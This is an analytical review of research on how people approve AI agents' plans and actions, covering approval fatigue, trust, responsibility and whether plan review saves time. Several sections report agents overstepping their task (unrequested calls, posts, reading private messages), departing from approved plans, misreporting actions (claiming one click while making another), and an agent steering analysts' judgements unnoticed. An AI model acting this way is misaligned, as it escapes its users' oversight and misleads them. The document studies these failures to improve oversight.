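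The drop from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command, or how many testers saw it late. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The automated check blocked about the same share throughout, so the later commands were probably not much harder to recognize.

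Without a false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary commands refused), the drop may not show that testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands early on, the same share as Claude Code users, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.9. If they still refused 3% later, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 0.2. But if they had become more willing to approve everything and refused only 0.5% of ordinary commands, their sensitivity would still have been about 0.9. Testers would have approved more of the dangerous commands in both cases, but only in the first would they have become worse at recognizing them.

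Anthropic published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had a product decision to defend. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the automated check's false-alarm rate in this test. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

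Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who keep manual approval may do different work from people who choose auto mode, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the reviews.

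People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. In one group, 34 people approved or denied 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

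Yan's participants saw plain descriptions instead of shell commands, made only 18 decisions, and faced a bad action in more than a third of them. Any of these differences could explain why they did better. But a higher share of bad actions doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In another group, a model approved some safe actions automatically, so 7 of the 10 prompts people saw were for unrequested actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, a slightly lower share than the first group. People may have relaxed because the system was already doing some of the checking.

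People seem to have approved unrequested actions when they looked helpful and harmless. When the agent asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved, although nobody had requested the call. Only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. An unnecessary step in a plan can also look helpful and harmless.

### How much of this applies to plans?

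The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often people would catch a flaw in a plan, because plans appear less often than permission prompts, take longer to read and concern a goal the user chose. These differences should weaken some causes of bad approvals but not others. This is an inference, since a limited search found no study that followed people's attention to plans over many reviews.

Habituation should be weaker within a single session, because users see few plans and the text differs each time, but habits may still form over months. The reviewers Yu and colleagues followed also read long, varied material, and their approval rate rose even though half of them had done no more than 17 reviews. If a plan's approval dialog looks like a permission prompt, users may carry the habit of clicking "yes" from one to the other.

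Rarity should matter less for ordinary flaws, such as a misread requirement, if these are fairly common in plans, but it should still matter for a step that would destroy data or send it to the wrong person. Wolfe and colleagues found that adding common targets did not help people find the rare ones, so users who regularly catch small problems may still approve a plan with a rare serious one.

There is no obvious reason for automation bias and plausibility to affect users less when they review plans than when they review commands. A plan is longer and more orderly than a command, so a fluent model can make it sound more convincing. A plan also sets out the whole approach before users have worked out their own, which makes a missing step easy to overlook.

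Having a personal stake in the result should help users catch bad proposals. In visual search, rewards can improve detection of rare targets, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when they conflicted. Users who care about the outcome may therefore still miss some unlikely mistakes.

Missing facts could matter more for some flaws than for others. Users know what they wanted, so they are well placed to notice that the agent has misunderstood the request. But a plan may include a step such as "clean up old files" without listing the files or the command that will delete them. The user would learn more about the agent's purpose from such a plan than from a permission prompt, but less about what will happen to the computer.

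People should therefore catch well over 13.6% of everyday flaws. The experiment with planted plan errors also suggests this, although its design encouraged people to look for faults. There is much less reason to expect people to do better than Anthropic's testers when the flaw is a rare, destructive step in a long plan from an agent that has usually been right.

As agents improve, users will probably catch a smaller share of the flawed plans they see, because flaws will be rarer, but fewer bad plans may get through overall. If people reviewed plans the way they searched Wolfe's displays, a fall in the share of flawed plans from 50% to 1% would raise the miss rate from 7% to 30%, but cut the number of bad plans approved from 3.5 to 0.3 in every 100 plans reviewed.

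## Does approving a plan change how far users trust the agent and feel in control?

Approving plans may make people more willing to use an agent, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A limited search found no experiment that compared how much control people felt with and without a plan to approve. In the daily-assistant study by He and colleagues, being able to edit plans barely changed participants' trust ratings. Older experiments on forecasting suggest that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change its output. But people can feel in control while approving actions they never asked for.

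These findings concern different things. Stated trust is what people say about an agent, usually in a questionnaire, while reliance is what they let it do. Someone who distrusts an agent may still approve its plan because a deadline is close. Felt control is the sense of being in charge, while actual control is the ability to change what happens. Someone who approves every plan unread may feel in charge, although the agent would have acted the same way without the approval step.

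### A little control makes people readier to use an algorithm

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, participants watched an algorithm, a human, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

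The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had scored on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

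The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could adjust them by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, even though a change of 2 percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5 percentiles. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

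Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study made more accurate forecasts when they could adjust the model's forecasts, because more of them chose to use the model. By analogy, people should be more willing to give a task to an agent if they can edit its plan, even if they seldom do. This helps when the agent does the job better than they would. But if a token adjustment is enough to persuade people to use a model, an approve button might also persuade them to use an agent, without making them any more likely to catch a bad plan.

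The trust ratings in He and colleagues' daily-assistant study don't contradict this argument, because participants had to use the agent for every task, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people chose to use the algorithm. A closer test would let people decide whether to do a task themselves or give it to an agent, and vary whether they could edit the plan, only approve it, or do neither.

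The analogy is also imperfect because deleting one step can ruin a plan, while adjusting a forecast by two points can do only slight damage. People who have ruined a plan this way might become less willing to use the agent.

### Feeling in control while the agent oversteps

Yan's simulated-day experiment measured how in control people felt and how much the agent overreached, meaning that it acted outside its assigned task, for example by reading the user's private messages. Some people decided whether to allow every action, while others decided only on actions that a model had not already approved.

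A third group of 35 people wrote rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Like people who approve a plan, they set limits before the agent started work, but this is not plan review because they didn't see the actions in advance.

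| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules first, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). All three groups still reported feeling highly in control on a seven-point scale, with no reliable difference between them. The result was similar when Yan left out 19 rule-writers who had joined after random assignment ended.

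Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules left the decision for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under a rule.

Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish why they approved so much. The approval rates in the last column of the table are not fully comparable, because people with a "Never" rule didn't get a prompt for that kind of action. But the missing prompts don't explain the gap, because when automatic decisions are included, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

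Whether these people were wrong to feel in control depends on what control means. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, but a traveller might be glad to accept $12 insurance. Participants had said beforehand how they would want an assistant to handle eight similar situations. Outcomes matched those preferences about 75% of the time for people who decided on every action and 74% for people whose agent had a model screening its actions. The rules group did not differ reliably from the model-screened group. So, judged by their own earlier preferences, people who wrote rules did not clearly have less control.

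Some people still went against their earlier answers. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "Never" to a similar situation later faced a prompt for that kind of unrequested action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have approved without reading them carefully.

The control ratings have weaknesses too. Participants gave them just before seeing a final screen listing everything the agent had done, and might have given lower ratings afterward. With about 35 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was fairly large, roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. Everyone also had some say over the agent's actions, so the ratings can't show whether approving anything makes people feel more in control than approving nothing.

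### Whose judgement does an approved plan reflect?

People can regard a decision as their own even when the agent did much to shape it. In an Anthropic experiment reported in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. Unknown to them, the agent favoured one option at random and argued for it without distorting the data.

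The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched its random preference about 50% of the time. Suppose a share f of choices simply followed the agent and the rest did not depend on it. Then

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86

which gives f = 0.72. So about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way if the agent had argued for the other option. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with it, and in 6% when it agreed.

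Afterwards, 52% of questionnaire respondents said the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. When explaining their work, 77% reused at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% said explicitly that the arguments came from the AI.

The 52% were judging the final recommendation, where the agent had less influence, so their answers don't establish an illusion of control. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent's preference favoured it and 36% when it didn't. In the main analysis, the effect on the overall recommendation was not significant by the usual standard (one-sided p = 0.069). Most analysts might have made the same recommendation either way, so many of the 52% could have been right.

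The choices of method are the closer parallel to a plan, because a plan often settles the method before the user has thought about it. A user who approves the plan could then sincerely remember the method as their own choice. Following a good argument isn't a failure of judgement, and both options here were defensible. But people might adopt a bad method just as readily and then defend it as their own.

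TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, some with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. With the suggestions, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's confidence in their answers nearly doubled. Participants weren't approving anything, so if seeing a ready-made answer raises confidence this much, the approval step probably doesn't explain all the confidence users have in a bad plan.

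### What happens to trust after a mistake

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, had 73 experienced users each read short scenarios about five types of failure and say whether they had experienced each type. People who had experienced a type of failure were more willing to keep delegating than people who only thought it could happen, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They also rated the failure as 0.6 points less serious. These associations are the opposite of what the original algorithm-aversion experiments suggest, which is that people should turn away from an agent once they have seen it fail.

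This doesn't mean that failures build trust. The sample was made up of people who used agents very often, so it probably left out those who gave up on agents after a disaster. People who delegate a lot also have more chances to see an agent fail, so their willingness to delegate may have come before the failures. And participants responded to scenarios in a survey, rather than being followed before and after a real mistake.

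Another possible reason is that users can recover from an agent's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' first participants could only choose whether to use the algorithm, whereas someone using a coding agent can often undo its changes and give it new instructions. Mittal and colleagues quote two people who discarded an agent's work after a failure. Both rated the failure as slight or not serious and would delegate again. One now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope.

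That person reviewed plans in response to a failure. This makes it hard to learn about trust by comparing people who review plans with people who don't. Reviewers might trust the agent less because of the past mistakes that led them to review its plans, even if each good plan they approve restores some trust.

Some practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that trust can also make people look less closely. The researchers warn that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

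Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest that approving a good plan may also make people less watchful afterwards, but agents don't always follow the plan. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Only 117 (1.8%) were about an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan.

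These counts don't show how often either problem occurs. The most common failures on Reddit were not the ones the 73 survey participants had experienced most often, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. People may be more likely to post when an agent ignores a plan they approved because they find that more infuriating. But the complaints show that some users expected the agent to follow the plan they had approved, and it didn't.

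Users can lose trust only over failures they notice. Across the 23 types of failure in the survey, people tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). If an agent departs from a plan without the user noticing, the user may keep trusting both the agent and the process of approving plans.

### Experienced users let the agent run but interrupt more

The best evidence on how reliance changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with its coding agent and its models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience,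 from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, whereas experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be spending their attention where it matters more, instead of on dozens of routine prompts.

The same figures could also mean that users supervise less overall. A user who interrupts after something goes wrong may be too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a message. Anthropic also found that Claude Code was working for longer stretches on its own. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as those of less experienced users, interrupting 9% of the longer turns means slightly fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones.

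A rough calculation suggests that the switch from manual to automatic approval doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions. Let m be the share of turns that users interrupt in sessions with manual approval, and a the share in fully automatic sessions. If experience changed only how often people chose each type of session, and all sessions had the same number of turns, then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

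0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

In the solution, users interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions (m) and 21% in automatic ones (a). That gap seems too wide, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. They may set harder tasks or recognize sooner that the agent is on the wrong track.

People with 750 sessions are also an unusual group, because most users never come close to that many. According to Anthropic's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

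The trend could appear even if no one changed their habits, because users who let the agent run may be more likely to keep using the product. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always let the agent run and the other 800 always approve each action. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second keep using the product, 160 of the remaining 400 let the agent run, so the share rises from 20% to 40%. Retention would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole increase, but a smaller difference could explain part of it. Anthropic could check by following the same users over time.

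Default settings also make it harder to infer trust from users' behaviour. Claude Code required manual approval by default during the study, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users who always wanted more independence and gradually changed their settings to match. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. A user who lets the agent run may now just have kept the default, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of trust than it was in February.

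Neither measure covers plans. Someone who lets every action run might still read the plan carefully first, which would be a sensible way to supervise, or might skip that too. Anthropic could distinguish the two by reporting how often users at each experience level ask for a plan and how often they reject one.

### Who feels responsible when an approved plan goes wrong?

A limited search found no experiment on whether approving an agent's plan makes people feel more responsible for a bad result. The closest evidence comes from two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, in which people did classification tasks with an automated aid. The researchers calculated how much each person contributed to the outcome and compared this with how responsible the person felt. The two were strongly correlated, so people generally felt less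 responsible when the aid was much better than they were.

A user who approves a plan from an agent that knows far more about the task may therefore feel little responsibility for it, even with the final say. But participants in those experiments had to classify each item themselves. Clicking "approve" on finished work takes less effort, which could weaken the feeling of responsibility, but it also gives explicit consent, which could strengthen it.

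Other people may blame the user regardless. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A logged approval would make it easy to blame the user in this way. For example, someone who carefully read and approved the Japan trip plan could still have ended up with the wrong route, and the log would record only their approval.

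Mittal and colleagues cite a study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), which found that students often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded the authority they meant to give it, even if they rated the result as a success. Approving a plan could reduce that regret by making the agent's limits explicit, or increase it if the agent then ignored them.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same bad result to people who had edited the plan, people who had only approved it, and people who had never seen it. Each person would then divide responsibility among themselves, the agent and its developer. The researchers would also need to vary whether the flaw was visible in the plan, because people who could have caught a mistake have more reason to feel responsible than people who approved a plan that looked sound.

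## Does reviewing a plan first improve results enough to repay the time?

Reviewing a plan is probably worth the time when plans are often flawed, the user can spot the flaws, and fixing them later would take a lot of work. This conclusion is based on arithmetic and on studies of related kinds of help, because a limited search found no randomised comparison of coding or research agents with and without human plan review.

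### A simple formula

The net benefit of reviewing a plan, in minutes, is roughly

p·d·L − (1 − p)·h·D − c

Here p is the chance that the plan is flawed, d is the chance that the review fixes the flaw, and L is the time saved by fixing it before the agent starts instead of afterwards. The middle term accounts for harmful edits, where h is the chance that the user spoils a sound plan and D is the time lost when that happens. The review takes c minutes.

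As an example with invented values, suppose 30% of plans are flawed (p = 0.3), each unfixed flaw wastes 60 minutes (L = 60), the reviewer harms 5% of sound plans (h = 0.05), and each harmful edit wastes 30 minutes (D = 30). If the reviewer fixes half of the flawed plans (d = 0.5), review saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 minutes per plan and loses 0.7 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.05 minutes to harmful edits, so it saves time overall if it takes less than about 8 minutes. If the reviewer fixes only 13.6% of flawed plans, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, review saves time overall only if it takes less than about 1.4 minutes.

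| Case | p | d | h | Review pays if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer fixes half the flaws | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8.0 minutes |
| Reviewer fixes few flaws | 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.05 | 1.4 minutes |
| Better agent, same reviewer as in the top row | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.7 minutes |
| Repairs and damage as in the daily-assistant study | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.11 | Never |

The bottom row uses rough rates from the study by He and colleagues, where about 12% of people repaired the currency plan and editing spoiled about 11% of sound plans. At those rates, review would lose time even if reading the plan took no time. The currency plan is a harsh test because its flaw was hard to see without knowing the agent's rules.

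The plan files that Abubakar and colleagues collected would take about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Only the top case of the four saves enough time to justify that. A user could also skim the plan. Suppose a one-minute skim fixes 30% of flaws and a six-minute reading fixes 50%. With the other values from the top row, the skim would save a net 3.4 minutes or so and the full reading about 2, so skimming would be the better policy even though it lets more flaws through.

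The formula leaves out some benefits. For example, users may find the finished work easier to check if they helped shape the plan. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* finds code that started from their own specification "a lot less effort to review". But the effort saved may not be a real benefit if the developer checks the code less closely because the plan looked good.

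L and c must also measure the same kind of time. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared developers using a coding agent with developers using a copilot, an assistant that leaves more of the work to them. Those who got the task right spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with the copilot. Including the agent's running time raised its total to about 27.9 minutes, roughly equal to the copilot's. A flaw that forces the agent to start again might therefore waste many minutes of waiting but few of attention. L is smaller for someone who works on something else while the agent runs than for someone who watches it. For someone with a deadline, c also includes the time the agent sits idle before they notice that the plan is ready.

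### The closest comparison: planning in spreadsheets

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* comes closest to a direct test. Its 24 participants, who worked in fields such as technology, healthcare and finance, each used two versions of a spreadsheet agent on open-ended tasks. Both versions used the same language model. One started editing immediately. The other, Plan Mode, could ask clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the plan and run it in full or only up to a chosen step.

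The researchers found no notable differences between the finished workbooks. With Plan Mode, participants did less refining afterwards and rated the tool higher for creativity and collaboration. They also stated more of their requirements when answering the agent's questions and fewer when correcting its work.

With Plan Mode, participants did less refinement after the work but had to answer questions and look at a plan before it, so they didn't necessarily spend less time overall. The study was also small enough to miss a modest difference in quality.

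The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from reviewing the plan. The researchers credit features such as the clarifying questions, which an agent could ask without writing a plan. They work at Microsoft, which has since released Plan Mode in Excel Copilot, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

For coding agents, Abubakar and colleagues call the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. They propose comparing changes with and without a plan file by how quickly developers merge them and how often they are later reverted, while controlling for the author and the size of the change. This would take little work because the data already exist. But developers may write plans for their hardest changes, which would make planning look worse than it is, and a saved plan file doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it.

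### What the Magentic-UI results can and cannot isolate

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for users and agents planning together. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows the user a plan as a list of steps and starts work only when the user accepts the plan.

They expect four benefits. Planning together can reveal that the agent has misunderstood an ambiguous request. It also lets users add what they know. For example, someone buying a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's website sells the official one, when the agent would have searched Amazon. Users may also be better planners than the agent in some fields. Finally, an agreed plan may let users watch the agent less closely while it works.

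The main test used simulated users, language models playing the part of a person. The agents, running on GPT-4o, attempted 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that have short, checkable answers and may require browsing or working with files. On their own, the agents answered 30.3% correctly. They reached 42.6% with a simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini, and 51.9% with one running on GPT-4o that had a human-written solution plan for each task.

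These figures don't show how much the simulated user's feedback on plans improved results, if at all, because the user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer if the agent failed to produce one. In the 51.9% condition, the agent asked for help in 10% of tasks and relied on the user for the final answer in 18%. If those tasks didn't overlap, they made up 28% of the total, which is more than the whole gain of 21.6 percentage points.

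The solution plans are also a problem because they often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from revealing the answer. They report that it revealed the answer in only 6% of the tasks where the agent produced its own answer, but this figure excludes the tasks where the simulated user had to answer instead.

Mozannar and colleagues think these results understate the value of human feedback, because a real person could interrupt at any time instead of waiting for the agent to ask. But real users skim, get bored and overlook things, and they rarely have a written solution beside them. The test also had no equivalent of c, the time a person spends reviewing. Magentic-UI's developers can switch planning and help during execution on and off separately, so they could run the missing comparison on the same tasks.

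They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. At least seven edited a plan before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Some said the agent followed its plans faithfully, while others complained that it ignored their changes. One person was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked experience with the system.

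Everyone in this study had the same features, so the study can't show whether planning improved the results. It does suggest that p should count more than mistakes. If an agent orders a pizza the user doesn't want, editing the plan would have helped even though the plan contained no error.

### A model of when to check

*When Should Users Check?* treats the question of when to check an agent's work as a problem of minimising total time. The checks happen while the agent is working, not before it starts, so the results are indirect evidence about plan review. But the reasoning explains why an early mistake adds a lot to that time.

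The researchers began by watching eight people supervise agents. After tracing a mistake to its source, participants usually told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work.

In a simplified version of the model, each step succeeds with probability q. If the user checks after n steps, the expected cost of the check and any repair is

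t_check + Σ q^(m−1)(1 − q)[m·t_diagnose + (n − m + 1)·t_redo]

where the sum runs over every step m from 1 to n at which the first error could occur. The user inspects m steps to find the error, and the agent then redoes that step and all the later ones. The time needed to explain the correction drops out, because the user has to explain it whenever the check takes place.

The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, and finds the next check that minimizes expected time from each earlier point. It schedules checks more often when steps are unreliable. In the paper's five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Starting after step 1, the best schedule is for the user to check after steps 2 and 3, then let the agent run to the end.

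In one of the experiment's tasks, the cooking game Overcooked, the time saved by an early check depends on where the agent makes a mistake. The task had 16 steps of about 10 seconds each, and the researchers assumed that each step succeeded 93% of the time. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. A check after step 8 would cut this to 70 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 15, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the check after step 8 only adds time.

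A single check at the halfway point saves an average of about 26 seconds of repeated work across all the places where an error could occur, ignoring any new errors during the repair. The check is worth making if it takes less time than that. It also makes the mistake easier to find, which the estimate doesn't include.

### What happened when 48 people tried it

The researchers tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked, once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a single check at the end.

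The intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them, 7 preferred checking at the end and 2 had no preference. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error occurred early and 2% when it occurred in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it occurred late.

The 13.54% probably overstates the time saved in normal use. It seems to come only from runs that contained an error, because each participant's one error-free run was not part of the paired comparisons. Under the researchers' assumptions, about a third of runs would have no errors. If checks slow those runs as much as they slow runs with late errors, the overall saving falls to roughly 7% or 8%. More reliable agents would reduce it further, although the model would then also recommend fewer checks.

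Most of the time saved was also waiting time. The agent's work took up 78% of the average task, and participants spent only about 54 seconds checking results and looking for errors. Each extra check interrupts someone who has left the agent to work in the background, and finishing half a minute sooner may not make up for that.

Another assumption in the model is that users always recognise an error when they check. In the earlier session, the eight participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. If users miss errors at the intermediate checks, the agent carries on from a faulty step and some of the benefit disappears.

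Plan review can catch a misunderstood request before the agent wastes any work on it. But a sensible plan would have given no hint of the errors in the experiment, where the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, selected the wrong area of an image, and took the wrong ingredient. A plan also would not have revealed the most common error in the earlier session, in which the agent described one action and performed another, such as reporting that it had clicked 4 July when it had selected 9 July. An early check on actual results is more useful for slips like these.

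### Does the agent follow the plan it was given?

Correcting a plan saves time only if the correction changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent follows edits 80% of the time and otherwise ignores them. The gains and harm from editing then both shrink by a fifth, and the break-even time in the top row of the table falls from about 8 minutes to 6.4.

Agents can respond strongly to small changes in a plan. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which piece of information the agent should look up first, such as a hotel's ratings or its prices. When they switched the priority, the share of runs in which the agent looked up a given item first changed by about 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

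The "default trap" is the mistake of judging a plan's influence only by removing it. In one set of retail tasks, the agent looked up item A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, 85% when it had no plan, and only 0.3% when the plan put B first. The plan's order strongly affected what the agent did, but removing the A-first plan made little difference because the agent usually started with A anyway.

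Approving a plan unchanged may have no effect on the agent's work, but editing it to ask for something different can have a large effect.

Changing the agent's behaviour doesn't always improve its results. Li and colleagues also had three models attempt 40 tasks from start to finish, in 1,080 runs. Having a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with having none. For the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval included or touched zero, so the plans may have helped, harmed or made no difference. This isn't surprising, since the agent could look up the two items in either order. Correcting a step that books the wrong city should matter much more.

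Agents follow longer procedures less reliably. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 bug-fixing runs by a coding agent using one of four language models. The agent's standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch, but nothing enforced this plan. Some models skipped reproducing the bug. When the researchers moved that step to after the patch, one model, Devstral-small, often kept to the original order.

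Even so, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Repeating it every five steps generally improved results, which suggests that a plan can lose influence as the agent's history grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. Part of the evidence is weak, because DeepSeek-R1 often failed by producing malformed commands. But GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out testing the patch, so users who delete steps that look unnecessary may make the results worse.

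Researchers supplied these generic plans, and users had not reviewed them. They still show why it is hard to measure what review adds, since writing a plan can affect the agent's work even if nobody reads it. A fair trial would need three groups: one whose agent works without a plan, one whose agent writes a plan and carries on, and one whose agent waits for the user to review its plan. Comparing the last two would isolate the value of the review.

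A good plan doesn't guarantee good work either. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of a model's intermediate solution steps doesn't always match the correctness of its code.

On long jobs, the agent also needs to remember more than the plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, on simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 56.7% of runs when it kept its full history, 22.0% when the system discarded most older messages, and 20.7% when the system kept the plan but discarded the rest. Mehta and Datta didn't keep the run-by-run data, so they offer this only as a description. One plausible reason is that an agent can know the plan and still lose track of what it has already done.

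Software can hold an agent to its plan more firmly. Magentic-UI tracks the current step and returns to the user for approval if the agent needs a new plan. The agent still chooses its own actions within each step, so the user is approving the steps more than the specific actions.

### When mistakes are cheap to undo, and when they are not

If a mistake is quick to undo, the user may do better to skip the plan and look at the result, which contains information that no plan can provide. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) argues similarly that when two AI models work together, advice on how to solve a problem can mislead the model that writes the code, whereas a review of finished code can point to a specific faulty line. That work involved no human reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to a user who can discard a bad draft with one click.

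On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI failed about 18% of the time, and its median failed run lasted 237 seconds. Even if every failure came from a flaw in the plan and users fixed half of them, review would save only about 21 seconds per task (0.18 × 0.5 × 237). Few people can read and judge a plan that quickly unless it has only two steps, which was the median length in that test.

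This calculation assumes that users notice when the agent has failed. If they don't, they never undo the mistake, and L has to include the harm the wrong answer causes. One Magentic-UI participant saw the agent taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. That mistake would have been easy to undo, but it could still have led a family to buy the wrong tickets.

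Review is more likely to save time overall when the agent can do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a private message to the wrong person. Suppose only 1 plan in 100 contains such a step, but the damage would create 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of work. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of these plans saves 0.01 × 0.136 × 2,400, or about 3.3 minutes per plan. Subtracting 1.5 minutes for harmful edits leaves about 1.8 minutes, so review saves time overall if it takes less than that. If the reviewer catches 50%, the limit is about 10.5 minutes.

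So even a poor reviewer can be worth the time when the stakes are high. But that reviewer would still let through 86% of the disasters, so the review wouldn't make the agent safe. The plan may also omit the dangerous action, or the agent may not follow it.

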